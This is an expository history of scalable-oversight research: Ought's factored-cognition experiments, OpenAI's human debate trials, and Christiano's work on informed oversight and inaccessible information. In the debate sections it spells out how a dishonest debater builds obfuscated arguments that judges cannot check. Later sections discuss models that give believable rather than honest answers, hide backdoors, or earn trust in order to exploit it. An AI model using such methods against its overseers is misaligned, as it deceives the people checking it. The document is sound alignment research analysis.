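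The individual chains give more detail about what went wrong. On one problem, three players quickly built on one another's work and got the answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one faulty line of code that none of them found in their ten-minute turns. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

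That account supports both sides of the argument with Yudkowsky. Some of the work could be divided, but someone had to work out how, and that took an understanding of the whole problem that people could rarely gain in ten minutes. Goldhaber, who led the project, thought little could be concluded about the larger question. He could not tell whether the groups had struggled because of the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

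### Questions divided into trees

Ought built a web app called Mosaic to test work that branches like a tree, as in HCH, rather than passing one set of notes down a line, as in a relay. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In nearly all of them, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. A participant saw one small part of the task, usually for 90 seconds, and could either answer it or pass on subquestions.

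Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and planned to limit how much they could read and write instead.

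In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Producing an answer to any interesting question required an enormous tree of subquestions. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And if experts or trained models can already give good answers, there is no need to reproduce their abilities by combining many small steps, as long as someone can tell which answers are good.

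The new design resembled debate. A judge had to decide, for example, what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions. Each question became a new contest, in which a different judge chose between two answers. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions.

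By October 2019 Ought had not yet shown that dividing up reasoning worked reliably. Participants tended to find tricks suited to the particular game, while Ought wanted strategies that would carry over to other tasks. The trees of assignments were also still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without reaching a decision on the original question. In response, Ought let the two experts agree to explore only one path down the tree, and planned to test single steps before whole trees.

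### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) reported a smaller, more controlled experiment. An expert, an Ought employee, read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert chose quotes from the review to undermine the case.

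In the simplest version, which Ought called depth 0, the judge saw only the claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes. Some judges might then assess whether the quotes supported a subclaim, while others assessed whether the claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four judges assessed each step and gave probabilities. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

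The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. Their median estimate was 50% for both kinds, and when forced to choose they were right about 20 claims out of 51. To combine the judgments at each depth, Ought chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The results were:

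| Depth | What a judge saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | The claim, with quotes for and against | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | One step of a longer argument | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the gain was real but modest. It was also fragile, because Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, and under two other settings accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% and 55%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false.

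One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". He meant that they were immature adults, and his review mentions that one is a college graduate, but the evidence against the claim was scattered through it and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal quote. True claims could fail for a similar reason, because a paragraph can make it clear that a critic likes a film even if no single sentence states it. These cases are close to Wei Dai's point about skills that are lost when reasoning is broken into fragments.

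Ought called the experiment exploratory. It concluded that judging an argument in pieces can expose some bad arguments, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It hoped that larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help. One flaw it listed was that the same employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, had written both the claims and the arguments for them.

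The most important comparison for the amplification program was between depths 1 and 2. Factored cognition needs deeper trees to do better than shallow ones, since depth is supposed to let a group do more than its members could alone. Ought said that its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges had also seen more text. The experiment therefore provided little evidence for or against the central hypothesis.

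### From experiments to Elicit

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to building software. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) introduced Elicit, a tool for making forecasts that depend more on human judgment than on statistics. Users broke a question down, recorded their reasons and entered probabilities. Ought planned to have language models take over more of the work, first by suggesting relevant factors and eventually by proposing whole decompositions.

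The stated reason for the move was scale. Human work was too expensive to make good reasoning widely available, and existing ways of training models did not suit questions with little data and slow feedback. Imitating people probably would not take a model far beyond them, and learning from outcomes is slow when a forecast takes years to resolve. Ought expected that exceeding human performance would require "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". Forecasting was useful in itself and would also be a way to test these approaches.

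Ought had started work on automation in 2019, when it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break questions into subquestions and look up the answers with Google. The system correctly answered about 30% of the questions in one test set, which Ought considered weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

Elicit later became a research assistant that, as Ought describes it, finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises their findings. In 2022 Ought still called Elicit's design an implementation of factored cognition, because it supervised the steps of a model's reasoning and not only the result. In *AMA Ought*, a question session that year, Ought also said that Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher, was interested in developing the machine-learning side of the idea. Ought had stopped running the experiments with people, but it had not declared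 the hypothesis false.

### Wentworth's argument and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the hypothesis had been hopeless from the start. In 2022 he published a statement of his intuitions that he called deliberately uncharitable and harsher than his considered view. He argued that ordinary work already provided evidence against the hypothesis. Companies have strong reasons to divide cognitive work well, but in his experience they do it badly even when everyone means well. In his example, a contract written jointly by a lawyer who knows contracts and a business owner who knows what the deal is for is usually worse than one written by a single person who knows both. He expected HCH to have the same problem, and thought that one subproblem nobody could divide might be enough to make the whole process fail.

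Wentworth offered the relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that people kept repeating work, that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the problem alone. Wentworth said this basically matched the official write-up, but it matches only loosely, since Goldhaber and Evans describe a problem that three players solved by building on one another's code. He also remembered the turns as five minutes long, though he said he wasn't sure. He did not discuss the film-review experiment, in which judging by pieces did somewhat better than chance.

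Wentworth also made an argument that did not depend on the relay. In a very large tree, some helper will ignore its task and send back a message that people find compelling whether or not it is true. Others pass it upwards because it is compelling, so the messages that reach the top are the ones best at spreading, even if the helpers passing them on mean well. Christiano had conceded a version of this danger to Yudkowsky in 2018.

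Several replies concerned how little the relay had tested. The players were mostly strangers with little practice at handing work over, and few of them worked on any one problem for long. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah had expected Shlegeris's cube puzzle to take more than 50 times as long by relay as alone, and so need about 1,500 players. He thought it would probably never be solved unless an expert happened to take a turn. He would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had 30 minutes. He also recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen hard cases to find where the idea was weakest. The relay's failure gave people who had already expected it little reason to give up on amplification.

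Other replies disputed the comparison with companies. Wei Dai pointed out that economists usually trace the inefficiency of organisations to members having different interests, a problem that copies of one person would not have. He was sceptical of HCH himself but thought Wentworth too confident. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Shah added that developers could teach one model an elaborate way of working together and then copy it, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on it, people should already be testing it on humans.

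Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, called trading real-world examples for and against factorization an "endless and uninteresting game". She wanted the field to find better ways of updating on research results, perhaps by borrowing practices like preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Wentworth replied that everyday examples provide far more evidence than experiments, and at far lower cost.

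He is right that they are plentiful, but they mostly involve people with different knowledge and limited patience, and amplification is meant to avoid both. The relay has the same limitation. Both give good reason to doubt that dividing up thought is easy, but don't come close to showing that a trained model with a practised method could not do it.

### Whether the results changed Christiano's mind

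Wentworth's post appeared after the turn and can't have caused it, but in it he recalled that in the summer of 2019 Christiano told him about an upcoming Ought experiment. Wentworth asked what the fallback plan was for when it failed, and Christiano "basically said 'back to more foundational research'". The relay had ended the previous November, so they were presumably talking about the later work on judging answers. Wentworth gave Christiano credit for having since done what he said.

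This is the closest thing to evidence that Ought's results influenced Christiano, and it is weak. It is one man's memory of a conversation three years earlier, and it covers only what Christiano would do if the experiments failed. It does not show that he thought they had failed, and Ought did not report a failure either.

Neither Christiano nor OpenAI appears to have cited Ought's results as a reason to change course. Christiano was informed about them. He had given Ought money, and he and William Saunders had devised one of the strategies it tried in 2019, in which the judge begins by asking the experts what procedure to use. When he admitted in 2020 that the promised demonstrations were late, he mostly blamed organisational problems. The physics questions he mentioned were the subject of OpenAI's own debate experiments.

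## OpenAI's debate experiments and the problem of obfuscated arguments

In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans began using physics questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that are easy to state and easy to get wrong, to test debate with people in all the roles. The team's main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) describes the format the team had reached by the end of 2019 and several worries about it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports rules that dealt with most of the tricks dishonest debaters used, but no answer to one of those tricks.

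### People in place of models

The team compared its problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. A machine trained on human ratings would have the same bad incentive if it knew more physics than its raters. A scheme that got honest answers from human experts might therefore work for training machines too, and one that failed with the experts would probably fail with machines.

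Each debate had two debaters who knew the physics and a judge who did not. One debater stayed honest and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, with or without a bubble. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

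The team had started with a less demanding test, in which debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read the transcripts. The team planned to compare these workers with people who had read nothing and with people who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. But the workers hurried, and the team then tried very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still did not work reliably.

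After that, the researchers stopped looking for a small statistical advantage and tried to find a format in which the dishonest side was at an obvious disadvantage. They mostly played the debates themselves so that they could change the rules quickly. When they later recruited judges online, they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected for careful readers who did not already know the subject.

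The team also said that a good negative result would be "a crisp problem that demonstrates why debate is impossible", at least for some kinds of question. Few research groups state so plainly what would count against their own method, and doing so made it more likely that the strongest objection to debate would come from the team itself.

### Three tricks and the rules that answered them

The first difficulty was that debaters could evade questions. In one free-text debate, a debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest opponent understood the question but pretended not to, and asked a new one to gain time. Judges lost track of which objections still stood, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive lines.

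The team responded by dividing debates into structured rounds. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims and then lists objections to the other side's claims. The debaters pick one disputed objection as the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight, and defends this by claiming that five of them are no larger than 10. The honest debater disputes that, and the dishonest debater then has to claim that two primes lie between 5 and 10, which the judge can check by looking at five numbers.

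Once debates had this structure, ambiguity became the main problem. One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The dishonest side could defend the increase in displacement by saying that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, and defend the spill by saying that it included the air. Each reading made one half of the argument true, and the honest side often couldn't explain the switch in 250 characters to a judge who didn't know the physics.

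Cross-examination, which Voss suggested, prevents this escape because the saved copy of the debater doesn't know which half is under attack. If the copy's answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks whichever half they make false. If the answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Since people can't be copied, the team approximated the rule by using a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate or by replaying the debate from the disputed statement.

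The third trick was looping. When a randomly selected debater chose the next topic, the dishonest one could return to the same question every time they were selected, so the debate never reached anything a judge could settle. This matters even if the dishonest debater never wins, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless for training. Under the new rule, a debater who wants to choose the topic gives up a small part of their score. As Barnes explained in the AXRP interview, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake wins the points back. A dishonest debater searching a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake.

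These rules help the judge by drawing on what the debaters know. If two physicists debate, the judge doesn't know which one is bluffing or where the flaw in the argument is, but the honest physicist does. The method fails when the honest physicist can't find the flaw either.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and colleagues had already met such a case in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that both jets would reach equally far without friction, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But one could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the error. A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but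 debate was meant to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other.

The team called this the "long computation problem" and listed it among its concerns. A year later, Barnes and Christiano believed they could produce such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. These are the obfuscated arguments of the second write-up. Even an honest debater who knows the conclusion is false can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

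Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors, apart from the possibility that it is itself prime. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding what divides it. The honest debater runs such a test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

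1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim is false, but X is chosen so that the honest debater cannot tell which. Identifying the false claim every time would require factoring the number, which is far beyond current methods. The dishonest debater then splits each claim again. Almost any claim the judge checks will be true, because almost every range of numbers contains no factor. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest side's proof contains an error somewhere.

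Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to make a real debate fail. The honest side could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error in the proof is evidence that it is correct. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that look like code-breaking problems. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked ordinary. Barnes and Christiano published examples about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without going through every step.

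They also described how a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a claim related to the question that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say, and be substantial enough to help the debater's case if the judge accepts it when it is false. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then does the same for each new claim. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

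A judge can't identify obfuscated arguments by length alone, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments for comparison, and both already had about 30 steps. At the end points, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

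### How one false claim hides among a thousand

The two researchers also showed how to build such an argument in formal logic. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater wants to defend. The debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true as far as either side knows, and claims:

1. $A$
2. $A \Rightarrow F$

Together, these two claims prove F. A statement of the form "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false here, exactly one of the two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

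The dishonest debater must now defend both. To defend A, they pick another uncertain statement, B, and claim:

1. $B \Rightarrow A$
2. $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$

These two claims again prove A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The same method works for $A \Rightarrow F$, with a third uncertain statement in place of B.

A true claim therefore splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. Starting from a false claim, ten rounds of splitting produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance ($50/1{,}024$) of finding it. An ordinary debate follows a single path, so an honest debater who has to guess at each split has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

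The honest debater also considers each of these claims about 99.9% likely to be true. They are certain that the whole argument is wrong but have almost nothing to say against any part of it.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. A reply called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough, because an expert may distrust an argument for reasons that are hard to explain. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will not. Barnes said on AXRP that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Most judges of an advanced AI's arguments would also lack that sense of what is reasonable.

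### What the theory lost

The original case for debate rested partly on complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time, memory or proof needed to answer them. In the table, "short" and "quick" mean that a proof or computation grows only moderately with the length of the question. "Exponentially long" means that a proof may double with each symbol added to the question.

| Class | Questions it contains | Role in the work on debate |
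|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can answer quickly | What the judge can answer alone |
| NP | Those where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly | What the judge can settle by checking one AI's answer |
| PSPACE | Those a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | What debate could reach according to the 2018 paper |
| NEXP | Those where a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof that takes exponentially long to check | What debate with cross-examination could reach |
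| MA | Those where a "yes" has a short proof that a quick checker can test using random choices, with a small chance of error | What remains if the debaters themselves have limited computing power |

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a quick algorithm, H, and treated a debate about a question q as a game. Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H decides for her:

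$$\exists a_1 \, \forall b_1 \, \exists a_2 \, \forall b_2 \cdots : \; H(q, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here a and b are Alice's and Bob's statements, $\exists$ means "there is a statement", $\forall$ means "for every statement", and a value of 1 means that H sides with Alice. If the number of turns can grow moderately with the length of the question, perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE. One such question, which no judge could settle alone, is who wins a turn-limited game of Go when both sides play perfectly.

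In their example, Alice says how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. In the proof he always does, because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues described what can happen without it. Suppose both debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about four too high and neither looks more suspicious. Bob has to guess. After three rounds the excess in the range under discussion is down to about one. After several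 more, when the range is small enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct.

Cross-examination had seemed to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The original version struggles with computations so large that the judge cannot read a single intermediate state in full. A dishonest debater can describe such a state vaguely and later claim to have meant whatever is convenient. If separate copies of that debater have to give matching answers about every detail, it must in effect commit to one version of the whole state in advance. But the honest debater still needs to find the error in that version, so the NEXP proof also assumes unlimited computing power.

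Nobody on the team had expected real models to have that. They had hoped that a model's own concepts might let it solve problems whose full explanation in human terms would be exponentially long, and that debaters would unpack only the parts a judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the debaters are limited to the complexity class P, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which roughly means that the honest debater has to be able to write out the whole argument.

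That is a large loss, because debate was attractive for letting a judge trust an argument after seeing only one path through it. If the whole argument has to be short enough to write down, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step, and the elaborate rules would add little. A reader proposed a similar scheme in which each side writes a full argument before the debate and then quotes from the other's. The reply was that the team would probably run debates much like this in practice, but that the scheme could not handle problems beyond the complexity class MA.

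Even with the problem of obfuscated arguments, debate can still handle arguments far too long for a person to read unaided, as long as they are small compared with the computation used in training. It can also handle arguments whose conclusions fail only if many steps are wrong, because random checks would then probably find an error. "AI safety via debate" (2018) had already warned that its complexity results were "analogies only" and that practical machine learning would not reach all of PSPACE.

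Barnes and Christiano conceded that their complaint about MA might seem academic, but they thought it mattered because experts are often right to be 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts they have learned through experience. Without those concepts the argument gets much longer, and the expert may be unable to find a mistake in it.

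### Why amplification was affected too

Amplification depends on a person or model choosing good subquestions, though no opponent tries to mislead anyone. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. If someone tries to find out whether RSA-2048 has factors by asking about ever smaller ranges, each helper can honestly reply that its range probably contains none. Nearly all the helpers will be right, but the combined answer will be wrong.

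The overseer can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it, which is the work amplification was meant to avoid. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought the problem might be an important limitation of both methods. The comment that set out this argument included a promise of a longer post. A reader later looked for the post, couldn't find it, and asked whether the problem was the main reason interest in amplification had declined. No one in the thread answered.

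To explain what both methods lacked, they distinguished knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning, which debate was designed to check, from knowledge gained by learning from many examples. A debater may have learned only from past examples that thinking about energy solves a certain kind of physics problem more reliably than thinking about forces. To defend this in a debate, it could claim that the energy approach did well on both the first and second halves of its training examples, and invite its opponent to dispute either claim. But as Barnes pointed out, an efficient model will not remember how it did on every example. The opponent would have to guess which half to challenge, as with the primes.

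Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look for either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or a way to trust what models learn from data without justifying it in each debate. For the second, they suggested learning the prior, also called imitative generalization, in which training searches for an account of the data that people can understand. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study this than more experiments with people like those they had just run. Christiano took up that kind of work the following year.

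### An old worry with new examples

This result meets the test of credit better than anything from Yudkowsky or Ought. Two of the program's own researchers identified a specific problem and said it undermined the hope that debaters could find the flaws in arguments too large to read. Barnes and Christiano led the later work, and Irving, who had worked on the earlier experiments, commented on drafts of the second write-up.

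Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier that debate can fail if perfect play requires more computation than the debaters have. They linked to a document that one reader said was private, so outsiders can't see who the others were or how they described the problem. The 2018 paper had openly assumed unlimited computing power, and it also discussed questions that were too hard for the debaters. It proposed letting debaters admit ignorance if they could successfully argue that ignorance was justified. An obfuscated argument makes that harder, because the dishonest debater claims to know the answer and the honest one can't show where the claim fails.

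Christiano (2021) made a similar admission in *My research methodology*, replying to Rohin Shah that the issues in Barnes's report "should have been obvious in advance", but that too many parts of the plan might have been broken for each to get the attention it deserved. The researchers already knew that real debaters have limited computing power, but they needed a reason to worry about that more than about evasive answers, careless judges or ambiguous words.

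Barnes and Christiano claimed only one new observation from the experiments, that in debates in ordinary language a dishonest debater can often create obfuscated arguments and make them look like honest play. Before this, researchers could hope that the problem was confined to unusual questions, such as factoring huge numbers, which judges might learn to recognise. Now obfuscation seemed to be a general strategy that would work even on a puzzle about melting ice.

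The evidence for this was thin. Barnes told AXRP that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Neither write-up reports how often judges chose the correct answer, so it is unclear how close the improved rules came to the 90% target. The logic construction proves that undetectable errors are possible, but not that a trained model would learn to use them against a human judge. Barnes said that others should not necessarily be convinced.

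The result probably convinced her because she had spent much of her time on debate working out which failures a change of rules could fix, and she thought no such change could fix this one. In the AXRP interview, she gave the obfuscated arguments problem as a reason for thinking debate needed another piece.

The case that it moved Christiano is weaker. In the same reply to Shah, he wrote that by early 2018, more than a year before the physics debates began, he already thought the program needed more fundamental extra ingredients. In his post, his example of how amplification could fail involves knowledge the overseer cannot check. Obfuscated arguments appear only in a parenthesis in the comments, as an additional reason to doubt that amplification or debate could work with very large trees. The experiments probably made him less hopeful that better rules could fix debate, but he had started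 looking for something beyond it well before then.

Christiano had discussed his doubts mostly with Irving, who he said was never as worried. Christiano thought this was partly because he was concerned with the worst case, while Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Irving later worked on a new version of debate with his colleagues Brown-Cohen and Piliouras. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* again used complexity theory to motivate this version.

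## Christiano's own open problem of knowledge the overseer cannot check

Christiano thought the program lacked a way to supervise what a model learns from large amounts of data. He had worked on this problem since 2016, before Ought or OpenAI's debate team ran any experiments. He restated it several times under different names, each time describing more exactly what the overseer was missing.

### Informed oversight

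In 2016 Christiano called the problem informed oversight. An overseer who trains a model by scoring its actions has to know enough about each action to score it well. An early example was an AI that has to produce original art. Copying an obscure work is easier than recognising the copy, so the scores may reward plagiarism. Even an overseer who is more capable than the AI in general may not know that the work was copied.

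One reader later told Christiano that they had never really understood why the problem mattered, because they did not see why an AI needed to create original art. They had also put off reading a newer post on the subject, which used the more serious example of an agent defending a computer system from attackers.

In these discussions Christiano described two problems with an uninformed overseer. If the overseer rewards only actions whose benefits it can see, the model's extra knowledge goes unused, and a less careful developer who uses that knowledge will have the better system. If the overseer approves actions it cannot assess, it may reward something harmful. In a 2018 podcast interview he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it.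 If they refuse every such proposal, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

The overseer needs to know which facts the model "knows", but does not have to understand everything about how the model works. The overseer can sometimes rely on a process's record of producing true statements instead of an explanation. This fails if the process has a goal of its own and produces true statements only to earn trust that it will later exploit, because the track record gives the overseer no hint of that goal.

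Outsiders found the approach hard to follow, and critics had to piece together how it handled oversight before they could attack that part. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a reader's account of how the plan handles oversight, opens by acknowledging that its author had recently revised their picture of the whole approach, partly because of Wei Dai's comments. The author thought that anyone who had not read the right posts could easily miss the change.

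### Universality

In January 2019 Christiano tried to define how much an overseer has to know. *Towards formalizing universality* compares an overseer, A, with a computation, C, that it supervises. One can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, so one has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it "believes" Black will win a certain line of play. Christiano allowed every reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs and required A to be better informed than C under all of them. No fixed overseer can match every possible computation, so A may grow with C, ideally staying only slightly more powerful.

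He expressed "better informed" as an equation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for our own expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the overseer's, and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those we attribute to the computation. X is any quantity with a limited range, and Φ is any simple fact about the beliefs of the overseer and the computation. The equation means that we would accept the overseer's estimate even after learning the computation's beliefs. Suppose the overseer gives a dam a 5% chance of failing, while the computation's behaviour implies 60%. If the overseer is universal, we still put the chance at 5%, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the computation to 60%.

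We would not expect a model's tricks to work on such an overseer. If the model designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that will let an attacker in, the overseer knows about the backdoor. The model may still get lucky, for instance by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. But we would have no reason to expect this in advance.

The definition of universality depends on who is judging. A debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Wei Dai's point that people lose skills when they see only fragments, which Christiano had credited in 2018, therefore reappeared as a weakness in his own definition. Christiano thought the weakness was probably manageable. The post's acknowledgement names only Irving, not Wei Dai.

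The last part of the post looks for computations that an overseer would find hard to match. Most of its examples involve searching for a program that has predicted well in the past and then applying it to new questions. If the program reasons step by step from axioms, the overseer can follow the steps, see that the axioms explain the data, and come to trust them.

A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer needs a "bridging" hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms to people and what they are doing. Christiano hoped that finding this rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He reasoned that a simulation that has to explain facts about people must already contain part of the connection.

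This reasoning left Christiano more optimistic, though he called some of it "pretty speculative". He still did not think any of the practical schemes he listed, such as training debaters jointly with the model they discuss, was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. He worried most about opaque computations that "just work".

### The translation example

An older, simpler example shows why dividing up a question may not recover what a model has learned. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah recalled people asking how an amplified group could translate between two languages if its members knew only one.

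Suppose a group of people has about 134 million pairs of sentences, each with one sentence in English and one in a language that none of them speaks. A model trained on these pairs can translate new sentences, but the group cannot.

For a rare word, the group may not need to search the whole collection. Someone can look up the dozen sentences that contain the word, and others can compare the English versions. But the model may also have learned slight regularities spread across millions of sentences, such as which of two near-synonyms suits a formal letter. To establish one of these, the group has to go through the whole collection. One person asks how often each near-synonym appears in formal sentences in the first half of the collection and in the second half. Two helpers each take one half, split it in two, and ask the same question about each quarter. After 27 rounds of halving, every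 helper has a single pair of sentences to look at and can pass the counts back up. The tree for this one question has about 268 million nodes.

To answer without building this tree, the model X would need the counts for each half, each quarter and every smaller part of the collection, for every regularity that might matter and not just for one pair of words. In his reply to Shah, Christiano said the main difficulty is that the intermediate results, such as summary statistics for each half of the data, are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to reproduce when someone asks a question.

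Ordinary training does not face this difficulty because it does not require a justification for what the model learns. It adjusts the model's weights slightly with each batch of sentences, without recording why. A debater that had learned to translate this way could be right about a word and have no way to show it, like Barnes's debater who had learned to prefer energy arguments in physics.

The group could avoid using the model's knowledge, but its translations would then be much worse than those of a competitor who used it. It could also train a model to produce translations that English speakers approve of, but a fluent and plausible translation would then score well whether or not it was faithful. Bilingual people can check translations between real languages, but no such people exist for knowledge that only a machine has.

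### Inaccessible information

In mid-2020 Christiano began calling the general problem "inaccessible information". He counted a fact as accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learns to report checkable facts will also report this one correctly. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting to hear it, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even if the model relies on a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* traces the difficulty to the reward signal, because nobody knows how to construct one that makes a model explain such knowledge clearly and honestly.

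The new version explained why training the model to answer questions may not help. Suppose developers take the model that predicts Alice's words and train it to answer "Is Alice actually happy?" They hope it will learn to put its internal picture of Alice into English, but it may instead learn to work out which answer the trainer will find most believable.

The believable answers score at least as well as honest ones, because the model can give true answers wherever the trainer can check and answers that only sound right elsewhere. Such a model may also be simpler, which would make it easier for training to find, because it needs only its existing ability to predict what will satisfy the trainer and no extra machinery for describing Alice's thoughts. Christiano saw no clear way to make training favour the honest model. Eighteen months later, the ELK report built on the same contrast between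 honest and believable answers.

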